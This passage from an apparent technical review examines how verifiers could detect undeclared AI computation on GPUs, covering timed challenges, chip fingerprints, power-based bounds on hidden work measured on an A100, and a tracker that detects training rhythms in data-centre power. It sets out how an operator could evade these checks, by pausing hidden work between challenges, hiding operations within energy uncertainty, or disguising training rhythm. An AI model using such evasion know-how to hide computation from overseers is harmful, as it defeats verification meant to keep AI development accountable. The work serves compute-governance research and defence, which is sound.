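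The delay shows only if the program leaves the chip no spare capacity, so Ivanov and colleagues wrote the critical part in the chip's native machine code and reached 99 per cent of its peak speed. The average time over 100 runs was 0.4941 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. They set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and expected about 0.5 per cent of honest runs to miss it. The main loop had 428 instructions. When they added one more that did nothing, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds, past the deadline.

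That version lacks one of SAGE's defences, code that rewrites itself as it runs. With this defence the program reached only 75 per cent of peak speed, because the chip could not fetch the new instructions fast enough, and the spare capacity makes tampering harder to detect. Checking the answer is also slow, because the verifier has to repeat the calculation on an ordinary processor, which took 22 seconds on one machine and 102 on another.

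Like ShadowScope, SAGE protects an honest owner from an intruder. It assumes that the verifier's program runs in a protected part of the same computer, and that nobody has altered the GPU or its clock speed, though an operator controls both. SAGE also relies on users to write programs that fill the whole GPU, since an intruder could use any capacity left free. A chatbot can't fill the GPU during decode, when memory speed is the limit.

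### Four tests of a GPU

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the verifier can trust neither the GPU nor the computer around it. They tried four kinds of challenge on two Nvidia data-centre GPUs, the small T4 and the much faster H100. The competing jobs were ordinary language models generating text. The tests included no training jobs and no attempts to hide a job.

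In a **proof-of-work** test, the verifier sends the chip a random number and a target. The chip must find an input that, combined with the random number, gives a hash below the target. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random, so the chip can only find a low one by guessing repeatedly. The function needs about a megabyte of memory per thread, so the search occupies memory as well as processors. If the chip makes R guesses per second and each guess succeeds with probability p, the average time to a solution is 1/(Rp) seconds. Other work on the chip reduces R, which lengthens the average time.

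The time taken to solve a single puzzle reveals little because it depends so much on luck. A free chip that needs 10 seconds on average will take longer than 14 about a quarter of the time. The verifier therefore has to add up the times for many puzzles, and Monfared and colleagues recommend at least 20. If the verifier accepts a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a chip fails only when its total time for 20 puzzles exceeds 1.39 times the total expected of a free chip. A chip slowed from an average of 10 seconds to 14 would fail only about half the time. Catching it 95 per cent of the time would take about 100 puzzles, or more than a quarter of an hour of continuous work.

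On the T4, a language model with 1.1 billion weights delayed the solutions moderately, and one with 7 billion weights delayed them more.

**Delay functions** remove the luck. The verifier sends a starting number, and the chip squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors can't shorten the chain. Anyone who knows the two prime numbers that multiply to N can take a shortcut, so the operator must not know them. The chip returns the result with a short proof that the verifier can check quickly.

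One chain would occupy very little of a GPU, so the verifier sends many at once. With 256 chains on the T4, the times varied far less than for proof of work and rose almost in proportion to the number of squarings, so a single late answer is much stronger evidence that the GPU is running another job. But squaring large whole numbers uses the GPU's general-purpose cores, while language models do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits built to multiply matrices. A job that makes little use of the general-purpose cores may not delay the answer much.

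**Matrix multiplication.** The third test occupies the tensor cores. The chip uses a random number from the verifier to generate two matrices, multiplies them and hashes the product. If the hash is not low enough, it tries another pair, so the time taken again depends partly on luck. The matrices in the H100 experiments had 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying one pair takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, or less than a fifth of a second at the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed earlier for a modern GPU. Larger language models running at the same time delayed the test more.

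The verifier can check that a product C equals A times B without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes thousands of times less arithmetic. A wrong product passes at most half the time. The researchers repeated the check five times, which reduces the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most one in 32. To run the check, the verifier needs the whole product, about a billion numbers, and has to allow for small rounding errors.

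**Memory residency.** The fourth test checks what is in the chip's memory. The verifier fills much of that memory with a block of random data, which the operator can't compress. At an unpredictable moment, it sends fresh random numbers, and the chip must compute hashes that depend on data scattered through the block. If the operator has moved the block to the computer's main memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch the data over the slower PCIe link. On the H100, with a 60-gigabyte block, fetching the data this way added more than 350 milliseconds, and response times with and without the move were easy to tell apart. A 72-billion-weight model left too little room for the block and caused a visible delay.

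Monfared and colleagues compared how the tests affected power use, memory and model speed over ten minutes while language models ran continuously. The first three tests ran without a break, raising power use and taking up memory, and the proof-of-work and delay-function tests noticeably slowed the models. The memory test, which ran at random intervals of up to two minutes, had almost no effect on power or speed. However, most H100s have 80 gigabytes of memory, and the block that the test occupies leaves an honest operator only a quarter of it. A hidden job small enough to fit in that quarter would not disturb the block.

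The researchers did not set alarm thresholds or measure detection and false-alarm rates. They describe the tests as indicators of use, not proof of it.

### Innocent reasons for a late answer

GPUs of the same model run at different speeds. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) measured more than 90 per cent of the GPUs in five large computing centres. Performance varied by 8 per cent on average, and the slowest outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median chip. Even with nothing else running, such an outlier would take 15 seconds to complete the 10-second challenge, so it would look more suspicious than the shared chip that took 14.

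A verifier can correct for some of this by recording a separate reference time for each chip. *PAL* (2024), a study of job scheduling on GPU clusters, reports that slow chips stay slow from day to day. But, as with a signature check, hidden work during the recording would make the reference time too long, and later answers delayed by hidden work would then appear to be on time.

Both declared and undeclared work slow a challenge, so the timing shows how busy the chip is but not what it is running. To detect undeclared work on a chip in use, the verifier would have to predict the delay that the declared work alone would cause. This is hard when the declared work is a chatbot, because its load changes from minute to minute.

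### Between challenges

A challenge measures the chip only while the challenge is running, so an operator could suspend hidden work when it arrives, answer on time and then resume. Random scheduling stops the operator from preparing in advance. This matters most for the memory test, because copying 60 gigabytes back onto an H100 takes about a second, far longer than the 350-millisecond gap. Pausing arithmetic can be much quicker, so for the other three tests random scheduling mainly reduces the time available for hidden work. A 10-second challenge once a minute uses a sixth of the chip's time, which also leaves less time for declared work.

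Challenging the chip continuously would close the gaps between challenges. Kimpson and colleagues show that a fully occupied machine has no spare capacity for hidden work, but such a machine also can't serve customers. Continuous challenges would therefore suit chips that an agreement requires to stand idle, if the parties accept the electricity bill.

Cryptographers have tried to make such puzzles less wasteful. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) describes a puzzle that can be built around any matrix multiplication the solver already wants to do, with very little extra computation. The cryptocurrency Pearl uses a version of this puzzle and advertises AI inference as a by-product. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimated that Pearl's network had the computing power of about 320,000 GPUs and found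 that it did no useful AI computation. The main mining software multiplied random matrices, which earned the same reward because the protocol checks only that the product is correct. The freedom to choose the matrices would be a more serious problem under an agreement, since an operator might be able to use multiplications from a hidden training run as its answers.

### Which chip answered

The verifier must also know that the answer came from the chip it meant to test. Basu solved Pearl's puzzle on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, an ordinary server processor and an Apple M2. The AMD GPU was nearly 500 times as fast as the M2, so a deadline would exclude the slower hardware, but not an equally fast GPU in the next rack.

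Ivanov and colleagues propose a deadline too short for the challenge to be sent over a network. At their published settings, the deadline is 2.3 milliseconds above the average time. A signal in optical fibre can travel about 230 kilometres and back in 2.3 milliseconds, so the margin alone would not exclude another GPU in the same building. Monfared and colleagues suggest adding a test of rounding errors, which differ between GPU models. This test does not distinguish two chips of the same model, and they accept an answer from an identical GPU. That would not be acceptable to a verifier, because an operator with thousands of identical GPUs could keep a few free to answer for the rest. Challenging all the GPUs at once would make that harder.

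A fingerprint of the individual chip would be stronger evidence. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) timed how long each processing unit in a GPU takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. The pattern hardly changed during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, and it distinguished that chip from an RTX PRO 6000, a different model, every time. However, they did not test two chips of the same model. The operator's software would report the pattern, so the operator might also be able to forge it.

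### Adding a power reading

A current probe on the chip's power cable could help with several of these problems. If an answer arrives but the chip's current shows no sign of the challenge, another chip probably did the work. If the current shows other work alongside the challenge, the chip is shared. The verifier could also time the challenge from the current, which would exclude network delays.

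Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders (2017) developed this combination in *PowerAlert* to find malicious software on ordinary processors. A trusted external device sends the computer a newly generated program that hashes part of the computer's memory. The device measures the processor's current while the program runs. Their model predicted the running time with an average error of about 5 microseconds, and extra instructions lengthened the period of high current.

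They also simulated ten days of checks at random times, one to three minutes apart on average, against an attacker who hid at regular intervals. Hiding for longer at a time lowered the risk of being caught but left the attacker inactive up to about 70 per cent of the time. When checks were rare, the attacker could stay active longer with little risk.

On an AI chip, a challenge might be easier to use as a reference than a chatbot, because the verifier chooses it and can keep its size and timing fixed. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the signature check detected training that ran alongside known inference on an H200. But Kimpson and colleagues leave combining several kinds of measurement to future work, and nobody appears to have tested a timed challenge together with a current probe on a GPU.

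## How much hidden computation a power reading allows

An electricity meter can run all the time without using any of the chip's capacity, whereas a timed challenge uses some of that capacity and takes measurements only while it runs. In 2025 Baker and colleagues proposed using a meter for their compute accounting, by multiplying the power at each moment by the chip's energy efficiency in operations per joule.

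The efficiency varies widely with the job and depends on the chip's cooling and wear. Baker and colleagues thought a verifier might estimate it with a small error for any given workload, but an operator that is hiding work will not reveal which workload to assume. In a paper from October 2026, revised in November, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work an operator could hide because of this uncertainty. Their *hidden-compute bound*, β, is an upper limit on the undeclared computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of the chip's capacity. For an A100 it was 1.16 in the worst case, so an operator could hide more operations from the power reading than the chip's rated capacity in the declared number format.

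### Why an energy total leaves a range

Suppose an operator declares that an A100 did 10¹⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic over ten seconds, about a third of its maximum. In the measurements by Kimpson and colleagues, each such operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the data, so the declared job needs 1,100 to 2,190 joules. The chip's overhead power of 59.8 to 101 watts adds 598 to 1,010 joules. If the declaration is true, the meter could read anything from about 1,700 to 3,200 joules.

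To avoid accusing honest operators, the verifier can raise an alarm only above 3,200 joules. If the declared job and the overhead actually took 1,700 joules, the operator can use another 1,500 on hidden work without raising an alarm. The most energy-efficient operations the researchers measured, in 8-bit arithmetic, used about 0.51 picojoules each. At that rate, 1,500 joules is enough for almost 3 × 10¹⁵ hidden operations, three times as many as the operator declared.

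In Kimpson and colleagues' model, a detailed record of power during the ten seconds would not narrow this range. The model lets the energy per operation and the overhead vary freely from moment to moment within their limits, so either could explain any change in power. Real chips are more constrained, because their power can change only so fast and their clocks follow certain rules. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who modelled these constraints could learn more from the record than from the total alone.

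### Two limits on the hidden work

The model assumes that the verifier knows the total energy and has confirmation that the declared work ran in the declared number format. It also assumes that the declared number of operations is correct. The operator controls everything else, including the data, the clock speed and the form of any hidden work.

Let C_max be the maximum number of operations the chip could do in the declared format during the period, and let h be the share of C_max that the declared work uses. In the example above, h is 0.32.

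The first limit comes from unexplained energy. If each declared operation takes between r_lo and r_hi joules, and the overhead power is uncertain by ΔP₀ watts, then over a period of T seconds the operator can hide at most

(r_hi − r_lo) × h × C_max + ΔP₀ × T

joules. Each hidden operation takes at least r_hid joules. Dividing by r_hid converts the energy into a number of hidden operations, and dividing by C_max expresses that number as a fraction of the chip's capacity:

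β_en(h) = s·h + b,

with

s = (r_hi − r_lo) / r_hid and b = ΔP₀ / (r_hid × F_max),

where F_max is the chip's peak rate in the declared format, or C_max/T. The slope s measures how much hidden work each unit of declared work can cover for. The constant b is the hidden work that the uncertain overhead could cover for even if the operator declared the chip idle.

The second limit is free machine time. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the chip's time, which leaves at most 1 − h. Let γ be the number of hidden operations that the chip can do in the time of one declared operation. The hidden work then cannot exceed

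(1 − h)γ.

Both limits apply at once, so β(h) is the smaller of the two. More declared work makes more unexplained energy possible but leaves less time to use it, and on a fully occupied chip β is zero. Since the operator decides how busy the chip is, the verifier has to plan for the worst value of h. This is where the two limits are equal:

s·h + b = (1 − h)γ, so h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ).

Putting h* back into either limit gives the worst case,

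β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ).

(If b is larger than γ, the overhead alone provides more than enough energy, and the worst case is an idle chip with β* = γ.)

### Measuring the inputs on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues ran three experiments on one 80 GB A100 to find the inputs to this formula. They measured energy with the chip's own counter and trusted its readings.

The first experiment measured the energy per declared operation. The chip repeatedly multiplied 2,048-by-2,048 matrices for about 1.5 seconds per reading. The researchers tried all 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. One arrangement kept the numbers close to the arithmetic units, and the other fetched them from main memory. The researchers calculated the number of operations from the size of the matrices.

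Energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format, 1.88 with the data and only 1.04 with the memory arrangement. The memory arrangement would probably have a larger effect on work limited by memory speed. Under the model's assumption that the verifier can check the number format, only the 16-bit results matter for the declared work, and these ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation.

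In the second experiment, the researchers measured the overhead by taking five power readings of the idle chip in each of five states, such as before any program had loaded and just after heavy work. The readings ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts immediately after heavy work, then fell to 76.5 watts by the fifth reading after that work. The researchers used the extremes because the meter cannot show which idle state the chip is in. Allowing for a 5 per cent meter error at each end widens the range to between 59.8 and 101.0 watts, an uncertainty of 41.2 watts. Using the typical power in each state would have given an uncertainty of 23.9 watts.

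The third experiment measured how much energy hidden work adds. In each ten-second period the chip did a fixed amount of declared work, then a varying number of extra multiplications, then nothing. The period's total energy rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the number of extra operations. The slope, which is the energy per hidden operation, was 0.53 picojoules in 8-bit arithmetic and 0.77 in 16-bit. To calculate the bound on hidden computation, the researchers used the lower ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.51 and 0.76. The slope excludes power that the chip would have drawn anyway. Dividing the energy by the number of operations would have included that power, adding 0.26 picojoules to the 8-bit figure and making the bound too low.

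The value of γ comes from published specifications. With 8-bit integers, the A100's peak rate is twice its 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so γ = 2. A picojoule per operation times a trillion operations per second is one watt, so the units cancel:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) = 0.26

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second. Uncertainty about the energy of these operations accounts for 143 watts, and the overhead adds 41. The total of 184 watts can power 361 trillion hidden operations per second, which would fill the remaining 58 per cent of the chip's time.

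| Share of capacity that the operator declares (h) | Limit from unexplained energy | Limit from free time | Bound β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.75 | 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A verifier could therefore reduce the possible hidden work by requiring chips to be either almost fully occupied or idle. But even a chip that the operator declares idle could use 26 per cent of its capacity for hidden work, unless the verifier knows its overhead power more precisely.

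### Why the bound can exceed 1

β can exceed 1 because the bound divides the number of hidden 8-bit operations by the chip's capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second. In the worst case, β is 1.16, which means the hidden work takes up 58 per cent of the chip's time.

Few programs reach a chip's published peak rate. Kimpson and colleagues' multiplications reached 247 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 308 trillion in 8-bit, so the ratio between them, γ, was only 1.25. With these rates, β* falls to 0.91. They kept the published peaks for their main result because a state with better engineers might get closer to them.

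The figure of 1.16 rests on a more generous assumption, that hidden work uses only 0.51 picojoules. That is the energy used to multiply matrices full of zeros, which computes nothing useful. An operator has no reason to hide such work, so 1.16 overstates how much useful computation the power reading could miss.

### A demonstration with matched energy

The formula also assumes that the operator can minimize the energy per declared operation, the overhead and the energy per hidden operation all at once, which may not be possible in a real schedule. To find out how much of the bound an operator could use in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same number of declared operations. One did no hidden work and used data that made the declared operations take more energy. The other used data that made them take less, and used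 the saved energy for hidden 8-bit work. A run with hidden work passed if it used no more energy than the average run without it plus three standard deviations.

Runs with hidden work of 0.19, 0.29 and 0.41 times the chip's capacity all passed. In the run with the most hidden work, declared work took up only 21.6 per cent of capacity, so the chip did almost twice as much hidden work as declared work. The formula allows hidden work of up to 0.72 times capacity at that level of declared work. The repeat that used the most energy passed by less than 1 per cent of the honest average, so the result was close to the test's limit. With much more declared work, the hidden operations would not have fitted into the ten seconds at the speeds the researchers achieved.

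For a verifier who knows only the energy and the declared format, the worst case on this chip therefore lies somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16 times capacity. The lower figure is firm evidence that a power total alone is a weak check, but it too may overstate the useful work an operator could hide, because the hidden operations used only about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, the lowest figure in the same paper for realistic AI work, the same energy would have allowed hidden work of only about 0.09 times capacity.

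### Narrowing the range

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far β* would fall if the verifier knew more, or could rule out some kinds of hidden work. Each of the first four rows in the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column shows how long 10,000 A100s would need to perform 10²⁵ hidden operations at that rate, if the bound applied equally to every chip.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Input that changes | β* | Time to 10²⁵ hidden operations |
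|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy and declared number format | – | 1.16 | 32 days |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed | Range of 1.09 pJ falls to 0.05 | 0.34 | 109 days |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the measured transformer blocks | 0.51 pJ rises to 2.53 | 0.071 | 522 days |
| The chip stays active throughout | 41.2 W falls to 31.3 | 0.059 | 629 days |
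| *Separate case:* first row, with hidden work in 16-bit arithmetic | 0.51 pJ rises to 0.76; γ falls to 1 | 0.66 | 56 days |
| *Separate case:* second row, with hidden work in 16-bit arithmetic | The same | 0.23 | 161 days |

The lowest figure, 0.059, is close to the 6 per cent error that Dean and Larsen thought strong auditing could achieve. The 0.059 figure depends on every condition in the first four rows, and a verifier cannot meet all of them today.

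**Re-execution.** In the second row, the verifier runs the declared work again on hardware it trusts, with the same data, and measures the energy. It therefore doesn't have to allow for every kind of data the operator might have used. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. When the researchers repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent. They assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which gives a bound of 0.34. With 0.2 picojoules, their figure for chips from different manufacturers, the bound would be 0.54.

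The verifier also needs to know that it has re-executed the right computation. This is difficult with ordinary training because different chips add numbers in different orders and round the results differently. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences for a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can repeat a step of its training on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get the same result to the last bit. A match confirms the data and the arithmetic, but not the clock speed of the operator's chip.

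Re-execution hardly helps unless the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip. The operator could run its chip at a lower clock speed and voltage, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that voltage alone can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the verifier's chip needs 2.19 picojoules per declared operation, the operator's chip might need only 1.46 at a lower voltage. The uncertainty is then 0.73 picojoules instead of 0.05, and the formula gives a β* of 0.98. The researchers also conclude that the bound stays near 1.

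They suggest three ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could report it in a form the operator cannot forge, the agreement could require the data centre to lock its clocks, or a sensor outside the chip could detect the clock's electromagnetic signal. Knowing the clock speed would also reveal the voltage, because the two have a known relationship on each chip. None of these methods is ready to use. The researchers give no value for a verifier who knows the clock speed but does not re-execute the work, partly because they could not vary the clock in their experiments.

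**Useful hidden work.** In the third row, the researchers assume that hidden operations do realistic AI work instead of multiplying zeros. To measure the energy this takes, they converted most of the arithmetic in one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to 8-bit integers and ran the layer on real text. Two versions, with different proportions of 8-bit and 16-bit operations, used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation. The confidence interval for the lower figure starts at 2.53, about five times the energy needed to multiply zeros, so each unexplained joule can power only about a fifth as many hidden operations.

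This step reduces the bound more than any other and requires no new sensor. According to the formula, it would lower β* from 1.16 to about 0.40 even without re-execution. If the verifier re-executed the work but could not observe the clock, the bound would still be about 0.3, compared with 0.071 in the table.

However, the assumption needs more evidence. Kimpson and colleagues measured one layer of one model in two versions, and they do not claim that all useful computation uses at least as much energy per operation. A model with many zero weights might use less, since zeros reduced the energy in their other tests. They also do not describe a backward pass or optimizer update, so the energy needed for hidden training is still unknown. An operator could look for arithmetic that uses less energy, but that arithmetic would also have to produce a good model.

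A chip doing declared and hidden work throughout the period cannot have the low overhead of a cold chip. Excluding the states in which no program or data was loaded raises the lowest reading from 62.9 to 73.4 watts, which reduces the uncertainty to 31.3 watts and β* to 0.059. About 70 per cent of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead. If a trusted sensor could measure the overhead directly, only the meter error would remain, and β* would fall to 0.030.

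### Whether hidden training would need 16-bit arithmetic

The two separate cases in the table assume that the operator would run its hidden work in 16-bit arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone secretly training a leading model, because they think training one from scratch with 8-bit integers is "not a viable route". Each hidden operation would then use more energy and run at half the speed of an 8-bit one, so β* falls to 0.66, or 0.23 with re-execution.

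Experiments on small models cast doubt on this. The 8-bit format MXINT8 divides numbers into blocks of 32 that share a scale, so one unusually large value affects only its own block. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it for the matrix multiplications in both the forward and backward passes of training. 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, and the extra negative value biased the calculated changes to the weights. With this bias corrected, models of one and three billion weights trained almost as well as in 16-bit arithmetic.

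Donaghy and colleagues also used 8-bit integers from the start of their model's training. Their result is less favourable: the model's error slowly diverged from that of a 16-bit version, and they had to change the model's design to keep training stable. Both groups trained models far smaller than the leading ones, so neither has shown that an operator could build a frontier model this way. But a verifier should not rely on the figure of 0.66 without better evidence that an operator couldn't.

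Chen and colleagues note that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips directly support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent extreme values better than integers can. If training in that format works well enough, an operator could run its hidden work faster than the 16-bit speed without using integers. Kimpson and colleagues did not measure the format's energy cost because the A100 doesn't support it.

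The assumption about 16-bit arithmetic also cannot simply be combined with the assumption about useful work, because both change the energy per hidden operation and the measured transformer workloads used mostly 8-bit arithmetic. To combine them, the researchers would have to measure useful work that ran entirely in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Estimates with a cooperative operator

A power reading is much more informative if nobody is trying to deceive the verifier. One experimenter estimated the number of operations in training runs on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer that draws at most 25 watts. The experimenter took the total energy and subtracted the energy the board would have used if idle, the energy used to move data to and from memory, and a fixed overhead for running any job, then divided the rest by the energy per operation.

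The experimenter had to calibrate these energy figures on jobs with known operation counts, and used 21 small language-model training runs that kept the GPU busy at least 80 per cent of the time. In each of 200 repetitions, a program chose 14 runs at random for calibration and tested the estimate on the other seven. The average error was 4.5 per cent, with almost no bias towards high or low estimates. In 59 per cent of the repetitions, however, at least one of the seven estimates was off by more than 10 per cent.

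The Jetson result is consistent with the bound of 1.16. Every Jetson run used 32-bit arithmetic and random text, and the calibration runs resembled the test runs, so the energy per operation varied little. The A100 experiment, by contrast, was designed to make it vary as much as possible. The Jetson estimate also assumed that all the work was training, with no hidden second job.

A follow-up tested less favourable conditions on two V100s, data-centre GPUs from 2017. Across 88 training configurations, an estimate based on power alone was typically off by 12.9 per cent. A small neural network that also used readings of memory activity and traffic between the GPUs reduced this error to 10.4 per cent. The experimenter then tried to make the estimates wrong by choosing unusual training settings that at most doubled the GPU time. The neural network was the easiest to mislead in this way, although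 it was the most accurate on ordinary jobs. The worst estimate from any method was 41 per cent too low, which means the job had done about 1.7 times as many operations as estimated.

Such estimates could still help a verifier notice honest mistakes in a declaration or decide which sites to inspect first. But a state that planned to deceive the verifier would probably choose the workloads for which the calibration was least accurate.

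### From one A100 to a data centre

The value of 1.16 may be too low for an operator that controls the clock. During the main measurements, the chip's software kept the clock within 3 per cent of a middle value, and the researchers lacked permission to change it. Their range for the declared work therefore leaves out almost all the effect of voltage. If the upper end of that range were 1.5 times as high, the formula would give a β* of about 1.45. A lower voltage might also reduce the energy used by the hidden operations, which would raise β* further.

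The readings came from the chip, not from a meter that a verifier would own. Yang (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, found that the built-in power sensor on the A100 and H100 samples only 25 per cent of the running time, so changes in power during the other 75 per cent may not affect the reading. Yang reduced the error in energy measurements by an average of 35 per cent by comparing the readings with an external meter. Nvidia does not document whether the energy counter that Kimpson and colleagues used has the same gaps. Any gaps probably mattered little in this experiment, because the chip repeated one operation throughout each reading, but a job that changes quickly could give a misleading total.

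An external meter would avoid this problem but would also measure power lost in voltage conversion and used for cooling. How much this raises the bound depends on how much the verifier already knows. According to the formula, another 50 watts of uncertainty per chip would raise the bound in the first row of the table from 1.16 to 1.31. In the fourth row, where the overhead already accounts for most of the bound, the same 50 watts would double it from 0.059 to 0.12.

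All the measurements also come from a single GPU model, released in 2020. The formula applies to other chips, but each one would need new measurements of its energy use, overhead and speed in different number formats.

Kimpson and colleagues leave the calculation for many chips as an open problem. The last column of the table multiplies the result for one chip by the number of chips, which is only a rough guide. The operator decides how to divide its declared work among the chips and number formats, and this changes how much energy and time remain for hidden work on each chip.

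Baker and colleagues give an example of how an operator could exploit that choice. Suppose the power readings show that one server did either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while a second server did either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims that the first server ran A and the second ran B, and presents the results of 200 operations. In fact the first ran B and the second ran A, for a total of 400 operations, so 200 are hidden. Each claim fits its own server's reading, so the verifier has to consider the servers together. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only declarations that assign each job to the servers on which it runs efficiently. The operator would then have to account for all 400 operations.

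## Detecting training from a data centre's power supply

A meter on a data centre's main supply measures the combined power draw of thousands of chips. It is poorly suited to counting their operations, but it may be useful for detecting a large training run, because the power draw of chips that train together rises and falls together. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, posted in October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues used simulations to test whether a verifier could detect this pattern at the meter, even if the operator tried to hide it.

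### The simulated site

A power spectrum shows how strongly a signal varies at each frequency. If every training step took exactly one second, the spectrum would have a narrow peak, called a line, at 1 Hz. In practice the line drifts because step times vary. Each step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheated chip or congested network link slows the whole run. Studies that the researchers cite found that such faults can cut training speed by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours. If a test averages the spectrum over five minutes, a drifting line smears across many frequencies and no longer stands out.

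The researchers had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one. They took the training job from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, with 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second, and added a slow drift. One main job has 90 per cent of the site's peak computing power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is inference at an honest site and training at a dishonest one. Both sites have the small training runs, so the detector has to distinguish a large training run from small ones.

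The researchers had to build their own model of how much power inference uses. In it, power use is a steady half of peak, plus three kinds of fluctuation. Decode adds noise spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz, because servers add and remove requests at every step and no fixed rhythm develops. The strength of this noise also varies slowly, as it might when an AI model sends different requests to different parts of its network. Prefill adds short bursts at random times. The researchers made these fluctuations large by treating the whole site as a single server, although the fluctuations of many real servers would partly cancel. This makes training harder to detect, but nobody has checked the inference model against measured power.

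### Following a drifting line

The detector is a *Viterbi tracker*, a method that the researchers borrowed from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, one every 8 seconds. In each frame it measures the strength S of the variation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and compares each with the frame's median strength, S_med:

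L = ln(S / S_med).

L is 0 for a frequency of typical strength and 1 for one that is 2.7 times as strong. The tracker then looks for the best path through this grid, taking one frequency from each frame. A path's score is

V = (sum of L along the path − number of rows it moves) / number of frames.

The penalty for moving reflects an assumption that a training rhythm changes slowly. Here is a small grid with invented values of L and the best path in bold:

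| Frequency | 0 s | 8 s | 16 s | 24 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0625 Hz | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.0000 Hz | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | **2.8** |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.5 | **2.6** | **2.4** | 0.7 |
| 0.8750 Hz | **2.9** | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The path starts with 2.9. Moving up a row subtracts 1 and adds 2.6, bringing the total to 4.5. Staying in that row brings the total to 6.9, and a second move brings it to 8.7. Dividing by four frames gives V = 2.2. The best single row averages less than 1.6, so a test that assumed a fixed frequency would find a weaker signal.

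The full grid has 23³⁶ possible paths, or about 10⁴⁹. To avoid trying them all, the tracker works from left to right and keeps only the best path to each cell, since a worse path to the same cell could never end with a higher score. Inference also produces some high values, but they are scattered, so a path either misses most of them or incurs large penalties to reach them. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

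The researchers set the threshold so that 1 per cent of recordings from honest sites would raise an alarm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected every run with a typical drift in rhythm of up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 per cent of runs at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with no drift but only 23 per cent at 0.4 Hz.

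A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about three false alarms a day at an honest site. That rate is approximate because each threshold came from only 200 simulated honest recordings, at most two of which could exceed it.

The tracker needs at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Two readings per second are enough only because sampling that slowly makes a 1.3 Hz rhythm appear as a false signal at 0.7 Hz, where the tracker detects it. With a meter that filters out such false signals, the tracker would need about 3.4 readings per second.

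### What it costs to hide the rhythm

The researchers then assumed that the operator knew the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification. They tested 46 settings across eight classes of evasion, including irregular timing, a shifted rhythm, a smoother waveform and mixing in other work. The tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of the recordings at 43 of these settings. Irregular timing hid at most 24 per cent of the recordings, and training then took about 2.6 times as long.

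Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid the training in most of the recordings. This strategy doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from the same amount of computation. To measure how much less, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million weights normally and with two forms of the strategy.

| Form | Five-minute windows hidden | Runs caught within 1 hour | Within 6 hours | Within 24 hours | Extra compute to reach the same error |
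|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costlier | 55% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |
| Cheaper | 73% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |

Catching a run within a day means combining many windows. For each window, the researchers calculated p, the share of 5,000 honest recordings that scored at least as high. They converted it into a factor,

e = 1 / (2√p),

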